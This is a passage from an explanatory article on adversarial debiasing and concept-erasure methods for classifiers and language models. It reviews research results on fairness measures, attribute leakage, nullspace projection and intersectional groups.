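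The last term is also needed because, without it, the predictor would never work against the adversary. Zhang and colleagues expect that the predictor would probably end up helping the adversary by accident, since each training step uses a random sample of the data.

Even with both terms, training was difficult. The method initially got stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers had to increase $\alpha$ gradually while shrinking the step size. The paper describes adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy".

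### How the adversary's input sets the fairness measure

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the adversary reads the model's decision, in the form of a probability, instead of its internal vector. What else the adversary receives determines which measure of fairness the training aims at:

| What the adversary receives | What training pushes to be equal across groups | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | The rate of favourable decisions | Demographic parity |
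| The decision and the correct answer | The rates among the qualified and among the unqualified | Equality of odds |
| The decision, for qualified people only | The rate among the qualified | Equality of opportunity (no true positive rate gap) |

In the earlier case, 60 men and 30 women are qualified, and a model invites exactly those 90 people. An adversary given only the decisions can predict that an invited person is a man and be right two times out of three, so training penalises the model. If the adversary's input also includes who is qualified, the decisions add no information about gender, so training does not penalise the model.

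The same paper illustrates debiasing for demographic parity with a synthetic data set. The inputs are a protected attribute $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement $u$ that averages one unit higher when $r$ is 1. An ordinary model learned to score people by roughly $0.7u + 0.7r$. After debiasing, the score was about $0.6u - 0.6r$ plus a constant. The debiased model subtracted $r$ to cancel the group difference in $u$, which would have remained if the model had only dropped $r$.

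Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, aiming for equality of odds between men and women. In their test set, 30% of men and 11% of women were high earners, so even a perfectly accurate model would have missed demographic parity by 19 points. Debiasing lowered overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and shrank the gap in true positive rates from 8.2 points to 1.1.

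Almost all of that improvement comes from levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off. The debiased model correctly identified 2 more high-earning women than before and 222 fewer high-earning men. It also wrongly classed 313 women as high earners, up from 120. If a high predicted income led to a loan, some women would gain from these errors, but high-earning women would hardly benefit.

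An engineer can also choose the fairness measure by choosing the adversary's training data. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the same census task, with an adversary that took the model's internal vector as input. Training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalise the treatment of high earners, and training it only on low earners did the most for low earners.

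They also found that the adversary needs surprisingly few labels. In most cases, labelling 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect. Having equal numbers of men and women in the labelled sample mattered more. It made the results steadier and the model much fairer, though less accurate. Balance is harder to get for a small intersectional group, since it means discarding most of the other records or reusing the same few people's records many times.

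### The guarantee

If a representation holds no trace of a person's sex, any decision based on it must satisfy demographic parity.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, derive a bound from this. Suppose a classifier uses the representation to approve 40% of men and 24% of women, as in the earlier hiring example. An adversary can use its decisions to guess "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone else. These guesses are right for 40% of the men and 76% of the women. Madras and colleagues score an adversary by adding these two shares and subtracting 1, so that blind guessing scores 0. This adversary scores 0.40 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.16, which equals the demographic parity gap.

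The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this one. For any classifier $g$ that uses the representation,

$$\text{parity gap of } g \;\le\; \max_a \big( P[a \text{ is right} \mid \text{man}] + P[a \text{ is right} \mid \text{woman}] - 1 \big)$$

If the best adversary scores only 0.02, no classifier that relies on the representation can have a gap above 0.02, even one built to discriminate.

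The score gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. In the earlier table of 620 applicants, an adversary that always answers "not a Black woman" is right 97% of the time but scores 0. Madras and colleagues warn that the more common cross-entropy loss, which does not correct for group size, can give an adversary the wrong training signal when the groups differ in size.

The guarantee holds only under several conditions:

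- **The adversary must be strong enough.** The bound assumes the best possible adversary. Edwards and Storkey give a version that needs only the best adversary from a family that includes the classifier in question. Beating every linear adversary therefore protects against linear classifiers but not necessarily against more flexible ones.
- **The adversary must do no better than chance.** For an attribute with two equally common values, this means a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it does slightly better than chance, the bound allows a correspondingly small gap.
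- **Training must settle at such a point.** Zhang and colleagues prove that a settled model leaves the adversary no advantage, but only for loss functions with a convenient shape that, as they acknowledge, neural networks mostly lack. Edwards and Storkey offer no guarantee that training settles at all.
- **The decision must depend on the person only through the representation.** If a lender feeds an applicant's postcode to the classifier separately, race can come back in that way.
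- **The data must be large enough and resemble the people the model will judge.** An adversary that fails on the training records could succeed on new ones.
- **The labels must cover the attribute of interest.** The proof for sex concerns sex alone, so extending it to intersectional groups would take a combined label.

Even when all of these hold, hiding the attribute guarantees only demographic parity, not the other two measures. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are qualified, and a model invites the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women. Both groups have a 50% invitation rate, so knowing a decision doesn't help predict the person's sex. But the true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women.

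Elazar and Goldberg state in an appendix that, on balanced data like theirs, hiding the attribute also guarantees equality of odds. This example is a counterexample. They prove that the rates for qualified and unqualified people add up to the same total in each group, but then treat the separate rates as equal. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) correctly distinguishes the two guarantees. It proves that a suitably fair representation gives demographic parity for any later use, and notes that equality of odds requires the designer to specify the later task.

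Madras and colleagues tested how well this protection transfers to new tasks, using records of more than 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its vectors to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Unfairness, measured by equality of odds, was about 20% lower on average than for classifiers trained on the raw data. Using an adversary that received only the first model's decisions helped little on the new tasks, which is a good reason to give the adversary the representation instead.

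Even so, the age group was not fully hidden. A new classifier could predict it from the vectors with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. Elazar and Goldberg found larger failures of this kind in text.

### From classifiers to language models

Most of this work concerned small classifiers, but Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, applied the method to BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. They continued training a pretrained BERT on the first sentences of short biographies. The task classifier predicted the masked words, while an adversary predicted the gender of the person described. They trained only the last few layers and discarded the adversary afterwards.

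To test the result, the researchers had the models complete sentences about women and men. They compared two debiased models with a control that had received the extra training without an adversary. In the control, the difference between women and men in negative sentiment was statistically significant, with a z-score of 3.30 (the usual threshold is 1.96). The debiased models' z-scores were 0.95 and 1.46. The results for positive sentiment were less convincing, with z-scores of 2.61 for the control and 3.02 and 2.25 for the debiased models. A z-score reflects how clearly a difference stands out from chance, but doesn't measure its size. The debiased models predicted text almost as well as the control.

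The training took about 18 hours on one modest graphics chip and covered at most 7.1 million words, about 0.005% of the 132 billion or more needed to train BERT from scratch. (The paper gives 0.0022%, which does not match its own figures.) The labels may be a bigger obstacle than the computing because, unlike most text on the internet, each biography describes one person and comes with a gender label.

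The two losses also conflict more sharply in language models than in classifiers. A classifier can screen CVs without information about an applicant's sex, but a language model writing about someone's mother needs gender information to keep calling her "she". An adversary that removed all of this information would damage the writing. Ernst and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once against intersectional bias, but they tested only gender.

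Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, try to do without demographic labels altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. At every layer of the model, a small classifier called a bias detector learns to predict whether the model will get an example right. It sees the layer's vector but not the correct answer.
2. If a detector is confident that the model will be right, the method flags the example as biased, on the theory that the model is probably relying on a simple shortcut. It also flags every example the model gets wrong.
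3. At every layer, an adversary learns to tell flagged examples from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the model to make them indistinguishable.

On tweets, with BERT as the model, this cut the root-mean-square true positive rate gap between racial groups from 0.243 to 0.137, while accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.6%. When the task was to predict occupations from biographies, the gap between women and men fell from 0.135 to 0.101 and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. Using all the layers helped, particularly with occupations, where the gap was 0.128 when not all layers were used.

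The method partly answers Ranjan and colleagues' criticism that adversarial training works only on categories fixed in advance. In principle, its detectors could pick up a shortcut that affects Black women in particular, though Yin and colleagues measured race and gender only separately. But the guarantee no longer applies directly, because the adversaries predict whether the method flagged an example, and a representation can contain no information about that while still revealing race.

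Researchers have tried at least one related method on larger chat models. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) reports large reductions in bias scores on BBQ for four LLaMA chat models, using a component it calls an "adversarial debiasing neutralizer". On ambiguous questions about religion, the smallest LLaMA 2 model's score went from 9.68% to −1.29%, where zero means no bias. The name alone doesn't establish that this component uses the min-max training described here, so these results are uncertain evidence that such training works on models of this size.

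These papers do not establish whether any frontier model uses adversarial debiasing. None of them names one that does, but they report their own experiments, so the omission is only weak evidence that developers avoid the method.

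## What an adversary leaves behind for a single attribute

Hiding one attribute should be easier than hiding a combination. The best-known test of hiding a single attribute is Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on tweets. Their adversary removed some of the information about race, gender and age, but much less than its score suggested.

### A fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg used 176,000 tweets for race and 170,000 for each of gender and age. The race labels came from a corpus where race is inferred from the author's location and wording, so in practice they separate African-American English from Standard American English. The gender and age labels covered only 436 people, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

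The networks learned tasks with no obvious link to these attributes. One was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, which the researchers had sorted by emoji before deleting the emojis. The other was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after the researchers deleted the username. They balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the tweets with each answer. The right answer therefore gave no clue to the author's group, and a blind guess at the group would be right 50% of the time.

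The test went as follows:

1. Train an encoder and a task classifier, with or without an adversary.
2. Freeze the encoder and use it to turn the tweets into vectors.
3. Train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from those vectors.
4. Measure the attacker's accuracy on tweets held back from training. Anything above 50% is leakage.

When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary ended up at 49.0%, which looks like complete success. An attacker with exactly the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The other settings were worse:

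| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed about three-fifths of the leakage in the best case, but only a sixth for gender. Task accuracy fell only slightly, by at most 2.7 points.

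The attacker probably does better than an identical adversary because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns but is fixed when the attacker trains. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had hidden the attributes only in the tweets it trained on, but attackers recovered them from those tweets too, with 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words seem to explain part of the leakage. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, such as "Bestfrand", and the encoder has few chances to learn to hide what a word reveals if that word seldom appears in training.

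The researchers also tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways:

- **A larger adversary.** This did nothing for race. For gender, the largest version cut leakage from 8.5 points to 5.4. For age, one size cut it from 7.3 to 4.3 and another raised it to 10.2.
- **A larger $\lambda$**, the weight on fooling the adversary. The best settings cut leakage to 4.9 points for gender and 3.2 for age, but none helped with race.
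- **Several adversaries at once**, with different random starting weights. Five of them cut leakage to 4.8 points for race, 4.1 for gender and 5.7 for age. Two of them made race leakage slightly worse, and with ten the network never learned its task.

No version removed everything, and no setting worked best in every case. Results were also worse on skewed data, and most real data sets are skewed in a similar way. When one racial group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the attacker reached 60.6% against the standard adversary and up to 69.4% against the larger ones.

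### Whether the leakage carries over

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the attackers had learned. Some signs of gender, such as the phrase "as a mother", hold almost anywhere, while others are specific to one sample. All the gender and age tweets came from only 436 people, so an attacker could do fairly well by learning what those particular people liked to tweet about.

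The team repeated the gender and age experiments with the original code, then tested the attackers on tweets by people not in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers got 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender. On other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and further tweets, most results fell between 48% and 51%. The exceptions were age in blogs, at 55.1%, and gender in 49,600 tweets by 100 new authors, at 52.6%. The paper doesn't mark that gender result as significant, and with only 100 authors it is hard to tell whether it is.

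More surprisingly, the attackers did no better against a network trained without any adversary. Its age leakage was large on the original source of tweets (67.9%) but almost vanished elsewhere (50.3% to 51.0%). Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage came from correlations specific to one sample and wouldn't bias the model's decisions on new samples.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. When an attacker trained on tweets fails on hotel reviews, it shows that the signs of gender it found in tweets don't carry over. The review vectors could still reveal gender in other ways, which a new attacker trained on reviews might find. A company that trains a screening model on past applicants and then uses it on similar ones is also closer to the original experiment than to the follow-up.

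Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race, which had leaked the most. Elazar and Goldberg had tested race on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the attacker did better on those, at 59.7%. This makes sense if the labels mostly track dialect, which should carry over to new authors more readily than an interest in certain topics.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The original experiment showed that an attribute can remain even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. The follow-up showed that above-chance accuracy by an attacker on one sample doesn't prove a lasting bias, and it explicitly takes no position on whether adversarial training is a good method.

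### Deleting directions instead

Nullspace projection avoids the contest between encoder and adversary. Ravfogel and colleagues apply it to vectors from a finished encoder:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. For an attribute with two values, its weights form a vector $w$, and it decides by how far each text's vector $x$ points along $w$.
2. Remove that component from every vector by multiplying by $P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The classifier's score is now the same for everyone.
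3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier beats always guessing the larger group.

The method is named after the nullspace of $w$, the set of vectors that $w$ maps to zero. Each round removes one dimension, and gender occupies many. For biographies encoded by BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds. Choosing directions by hand works much less well. After they removed ten directions based on word pairs such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier could still sort words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten learned directions.

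After 35 rounds of the method on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. This result is consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers only linear classifiers.

It also made decisions fairer but less accurate. In the BERT biographies, the root-mean-square true positive rate gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. On the most skewed tweets, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.45 to 0.15, and accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 84% to 67%.

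### Why a classifier is a poor stand-in for an attribute

Adversarial debiasing and nullspace projection both assume that whatever a gender classifier relies on is gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can fail under very favourable conditions. A gender classifier may use profession even when gender features alone already give 100% accuracy.

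This happens because, among perfect classifiers, training tends to produce the one with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest examples. If profession correlates with gender among those examples, using profession widens the margin.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with diagrams of a two-dimensional representation, to which one can add numbers. Let the first coordinate stand for profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and the second for gender (positive for women). There are three women, and three men who are their mirror images:

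| Person | Vector | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, nurse | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Woman, surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Man, nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A gender classifier that reads only the second coordinate classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest people are 1 unit from its boundary. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally is also correct for everyone, but the nearest people are 1.41 units away. Training for the largest margin therefore produces the equally weighted classifier, $w = (1, 1)$, and nullspace projection deletes a mixture of gender and profession.

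Before the deletion, a fair profession classifier could use the first coordinate, ignore gender and make no mistakes. Afterwards, the same classifier has no information about two people and sorts the rest by gender, labeling the women surgeons and the men nurses. A second round would delete the only direction left and put everyone at (0, 0).

(A refinement that Ravfogel and colleagues propose would avoid the problem here. They train each round's gender classifier on people from a single profession. All the nurses have the same first coordinate, so the classifier would have to use the second. Real representations are messier, and it may help less there.)

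For adversarial removal, suppose instead that the encoder must compress two coordinates into one number, and that the profession classifier and the adversary both depend only on whether that number is positive. The four people are a female nurse at (1, 1), a male nurse at (4, −1), a male surgeon at (−1, −1) and a female surgeon at (−4, 1).

- An encoder that passes on only profession gives 1, 4, −1 and −4. The signs are right about everyone's profession and match gender for two people out of four.
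- An encoder that adds the two coordinates and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41, 2.12, −1.41 and −2.12. The signs are the same, so the adversary is again at 50%.

The mixed encoder keeps the people nearest the boundary further from it, so it looks better for the task, and the adversary's accuracy doesn't reveal the harm it does to new people. A male nurse with weaker signs of his profession, at (0.5, −1), gets a negative score and is classified as a surgeon, while a woman at (0.5, 1) is still classified as a nurse. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, an encoder of this kind also scores better on the full objective, which includes the adversary.

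The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The representation splits cleanly into coordinates for the attribute and coordinates for the task.
- The attribute's own coordinates are enough to separate the groups with a straight boundary.
- Among the examples nearest the boundary, the task features line up with the attribute.
- The encoder is frozen, with at most one linear layer trained on top of it.
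- Training maximises the margin.

Large models are unlikely to satisfy all of these assumptions, but not every violation weakens the argument. A clean split between features makes removal easier, so the tangled features of a real model probably make the problem worse. Correlations between task and attribute are common in real data. The frozen encoder is a more serious restriction, because fine-tuning a large model can change many layers at once. The proof also assumes a linear adversary, and in the example, an adversary that could set several cut-offs would identify everyone's gender under either encoder. Finally, the proofs show that a bad solution can win, but not how bad it will be.

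Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions, on fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They measured reliance on the attribute by accuracy on the people who break the correlation, for instance happy tweets from the group that mostly wrote sad ones:

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on these people}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on them}} \right|$$

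If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and $f$ gets 60%, the score is 0.25.

Adversarial training did not significantly lower this score on tweets when the attribute was gender or race. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, it lowered the score but left it well above zero, and it made a clean classifier, one that did not use the unwanted feature, start relying on it. Nullspace projection eventually pushed clean tweet classifiers below 60% accuracy, though it should have had nothing to remove. These experiments may overstate the damage in normal use because they left the task classifier frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain its last layer.

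### Diverse adversaries and unstable training

If five adversaries beat one, it may be because they look for different clues. But nothing in Elazar and Goldberg's design made them do so, and Han and colleagues found that ordinary groups of adversaries tend to learn much the same thing. They added a penalty whenever two adversaries' internal vectors overlap:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert h_i^\top h_j \rVert_F^2$$

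Here $h_i$ holds the vectors that adversary $i$ computes from the encoder's representation. The sum is zero when each adversary's vectors are orthogonal to those of every other adversary, so each one has to learn a different way to predict race.

They trained on skewed tweets, tested on balanced ones and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the gap in true positive rate between the two racial groups, with its standard deviation over the ten runs.

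| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Attacker on the hidden vector | Attacker on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| Nullspace projection | 68.5% | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

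The diverse adversaries did best on fairness, and their results varied about half as much as those of a single adversary. With one adversary, the gap could easily be 9 points or 17 depending on the random seed, so a good result from a single training run may be luck. Diversity also needs tuning, because too large a penalty reduced accuracy and widened the gap again.

### Tests from 2026

These experiments used small networks that few people would choose today. More recent work suggests that the basic problem persists in newer models, although few studies have directly tested adversarial training on large ones.

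In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared several earlier removal methods, one of them adversarial, on the race-labelled tweets and the biographies, using a fine-tuned BERT. They judged each method by the highest accuracy that any of various nonlinear attackers could reach. Even the best earlier method left attackers 12 to 14 points above chance. Their own method, which minimises a general measure of statistical dependence instead of opposing one adversary, brought them close to chance, so the failure is not inevitable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still warns that with existing nonlinear methods it is uncertain whether an attribute has been removed or has only become harder to recover.

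Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on a modern chat model in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays while an adversary tried to predict the patient's race, as recorded by the hospital, from the model's vector at the last position of the prompt. They trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights fixed. The five race categories were equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

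After training without an adversary, a linear attacker reached 23.0% on that vector. With the adversary, it reached 20.3%, and a nonlinear attacker reached 20.6%. The summaries were almost as close to the reference summaries as before. This appears to be a clear success, which the tweet experiments never achieved.

This result is fragile, though. The researchers had picked the best moment to stop, and another 800 training steps brought the attackers back to about 23%. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 halved the overlap with the reference summaries and left the linear attacker at 22.8%. There were also only about 3 points to remove in the first place. The average of the vectors at all positions contained much more to remove, and attackers on it still reached 27% to 33%. When Liu and colleagues applied a stronger adversary to this average, the best result was 30.8%.

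An attacker given only the finished summaries scored 29.9%, compared with 29.8% on summaries written by clinicians. Some of this score may come from medical facts that a good summary has to include.

### Present or used

In Han and colleagues' experiment, an attacker could read race from the hidden vector about 85% of the time, whether or not the model was trained with adversaries. Yet the diverse adversaries cut the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 points to 8.4. Nullspace projection removed much more of the information but left a gap of 25.1 points. A leakage score is therefore a poor guide to how unfair the decisions are.

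The guarantee behind adversarial debiasing covers only representations that contain no information about the attribute. If a representation contains information about race, the classifier may or may not use it. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to Elazar and Goldberg, who counted any leakage as failure. The objection is fair if only one classifier will ever use the representations. It is weaker if other people will train new classifiers on them, or if the aim is privacy, because any remaining information could then be used.

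Testing whether a model uses some information requires changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT with nullspace projection, using grammatical information instead of protected attributes. A linear classifier could tell from BERT's vectors, with 85% accuracy, whether a word began a phrase, yet deleting that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Parts of speech were about as easy to read from the vectors, at 92%, but deleting them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of directions at random cut it only to 89.7%.

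A drop like this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nullspace projection also damages classifiers that never used the information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions hurt the main task more than nullspace projection did in two of three cases. More precise deletion methods avoided this problem. The result for phrases is harder to dismiss, because collateral damage can't explain why a model works as well as before.

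Newer models show the same separation. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B. Switching off one set reduced racial stereotyping about professions by 34%, while the model's accuracy at recognising race from names fell by only 2%. Other choices of features did much worse, and one kind could raise racial bias by over 95%. For truthfulness, which is not a protected attribute, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an overlap of only about 12% between the features that a classifier reads and those that drive the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise cautions that a model may not use a property that can be read from it.

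*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) shifted a model's internal vectors and found that the demographic information in them affected its credit decisions. The study also searched for individual features that stood for race but found none, possibly because the information was spread over many features.

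## What changes when several attributes are penalised together

An adversary can narrow the gap on one attribute while leaving much of the information about it in place. The further claim by Ranjan and colleagues, that adversarial training does less for combinations than for single attributes, needs an argument roughly like this:

1. Adversaries that each look for one attribute can miss a bias that falls on a combination.
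2. An adversary that looks for combinations needs enough people in each group, and the number of groups grows much faster than the number of attributes.
3. It also needs data that records every attribute for the same person, which is rare.
4. Penalties for different attributes can pull the model in opposite directions.
5. Adversarial debiasing therefore achieves less for intersectional groups than for single attributes.

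### Two adversaries and 620 applicants

In the earlier example of 620 applicants, the success rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, but only 2 of the 20 Black women succeed. An engineer might train one adversary to predict sex and another to predict race. When aiming for demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary only the model's decision.

Of the 310 successful applicants, 60 are women, and so are 60 of the 310 unsuccessful ones. The best adversary for predicting sex therefore assigns a 19.4% probability that an applicant is a woman, whatever the decision. The numbers for race are the same. Since neither adversary's prediction depends on the decision, a small change in the decisions would not change either prediction, and the model receives a gradient of zero.

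The two adversaries' penalties would even discourage a repair. Suppose the model started accepting 10 of the 20 Black women and changed nothing else. Women would then succeed 57% of the time and men 50%, so the sex adversary could predict sex better than before and its penalty would rise. The same would happen with race. To avoid both penalties, the model would also have to accept 8 fewer white women, 8 fewer Black men and 8 more white men. The task loss might push the model towards these changes if the applicants' merits justified them, but the adversaries would not.

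Giving the adversaries the correct answer as well may not help. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large and merit is unrelated to race and sex, this model satisfies demographic parity and equality of opportunity for race and for sex separately.

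### One adversary for all four groups

The obvious remedy is a single adversary that predicts the combined label. The method allows this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it makes no assumptions about the protected variable. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports tests on biographies with a protected attribute of more than two values. In those tests, adversaries that also received the correct answer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than standard ones.

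In the 620-applicant table, though, the combined adversary has little to work with. One can measure its uncertainty about an applicant's group in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With $p_g$ as the share of applicants in group $g$, the uncertainty before the adversary sees any decision is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g \approx 1.42 \text{ bits}$$

Seeing the decision lowers the adversary's uncertainty about an applicant's group by about 0.024 bits, or 1.7%. White men are 192 of the 310 successful applicants and 208 of the 310 unsuccessful ones, so the adversary's best guess is always "white man". That guess is right 64.5% of the time, whether or not the adversary sees the decisions. An engineer who monitored only the adversary's accuracy would conclude that the model was fair.

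Some signal remains, however. The chance that an applicant is a Black woman is 0.6% after a success and 5.8% after a rejection. Cross-entropy loss depends on probabilities, not just on the top guess, so an adversary trained on it would learn this difference and pass a small gradient to the model.

Weighting the groups equally makes the signal much stronger. If each group counts for a quarter of the loss, the adversary starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the applicant's group, and the decision removes 0.13 bits. The adversary then predicts "Black woman" for every rejected applicant, and its average accuracy over the four groups is 37%, compared with 25% without the decision. The weakness therefore lies largely in how the loss treats small groups, which an engineer can change. However, equal weighting means that 20 people supply a quarter of the training signal.

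Another option is to give the sex adversary each applicant's race as well. Among Black applicants, 3% of those who succeed are women, compared with 30% of those who don't. The decision is now informative about sex, and this adversary can recover the full 0.024 bits. Separate adversaries therefore miss the bias because they are kept separate, not because of a limit on adversarial training in general.

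### What a richer representation could reveal

These calculations assume that the adversary receives only the final decision. Many systems instead give it the model's internal vector, which may reveal sex and race even when the decisions reveal neither.

Separate adversaries for race and sex could help if the classifier singles out Black women by combining a trace of race with a trace of sex. Removing both traces would stop this, even though neither adversary was trained to detect Black women specifically.

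Using a separate adversary for each attribute doesn't work if the vector contains the combination without its parts. Suppose the four groups are equally large and one coordinate of the vector is +1 for Black men and white women and −1 for Black women and white men. Someone who knows this number still has even odds of guessing the person's sex or their race, but has narrowed the four possible groups to two. Both adversaries would be at chance, so the guarantee from hiding an attribute would hold for sex and for race but not for the combination.

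It is hard to say how often real encoders learn such a coordinate. It would help them predict past decisions that follow that pattern, but an exact balance seems unlikely. The more common problem is that adversarial training leaves traces of even a single attribute, and a classifier can still combine those traces.

### Groups, data and labels

An adversary that targets combinations of attributes has to learn what distinguishes each group from the rest. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses tweets labelled for hate speech and for the author's gender, age, race and location. About 23,000 training tweets remained after those missing one or more labels were discarded. Four attributes with two values each give 16 intersectional groups, so the average group has about 1,400 tweets.

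Groups in real data are much less even in size. The same paper uses biographies of nurses and surgeons, labelled by gender and by whether the person is based in a wealthy country. Of the nurses, 87% are women and 97.5% are based in wealthy countries. If the two attributes are unrelated, men based in poorer countries make up about 3 in every 1,000 nurses. An adversary therefore has few examples for learning how these men's biographies differ, and an auditor has equally few for checking the result.

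Kearns and colleagues offer a partial answer. They show that the data needed to check all the combinations of $d$ attributes to within an error $\varepsilon$ grows only as $d/\varepsilon^2$, although the number of groups grows exponentially with $d$. However, their measure, like the version of statistical parity described earlier, weights each gap by the group's size. This makes the gaps easier to estimate, but even a large gap counts for little if the group is tiny.

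Missing labels are another obstacle. If a data set records each of four attributes for a random 70% of people, it records all four for only 24%. Researchers can infer the missing labels, but errors accumulate as attributes are combined. Subramanian and colleagues inferred economic status from the places and institutions mentioned in each biography, and their labels were 93% accurate in a manual check of more than 200 biographies. If a second attribute were inferred with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, both labels would be right about 86% of the time.

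### Penalties that pull against each other

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, illustrate their measure of intersectional fairness with four groups whose rates of favourable decisions are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The same numbers also show how two penalties can conflict. Assume that the groups are equally large:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Sex gap | Race gap | Widest gap |
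|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Middle groups swap | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Worst-off group gains | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Swapping the rates of the two middle groups lowers the sex penalty but raises the race penalty. If both penalties are proportional to the gaps and have equal weight, these effects cancel, and non-white women gain nothing whether or not the swap happens. Raising the rate for non-white women narrows all three gaps, so the penalties don't have to conflict. Whether they do depends on which changes the model can make most easily.

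Chen and colleagues found that reject option classification, a non-adversarial method, tends to help one disadvantaged group at the expense of another. It changes only the decisions the model is least certain about, in favour of the group it is meant to help. The model tends to be least certain about people with one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute, so a correction for sex takes favourable decisions from non-white men and gives them to white women.

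Across the 11 methods that Chen and colleagues compared, the average loss of accuracy rose only from 2.1% when a method dealt with one attribute to 2.4% when it dealt with two. The average loss in F1 score, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer answer, roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. Adversarial debiasing did not lower either score on average, with one attribute or two.

### Leaving an attribute out

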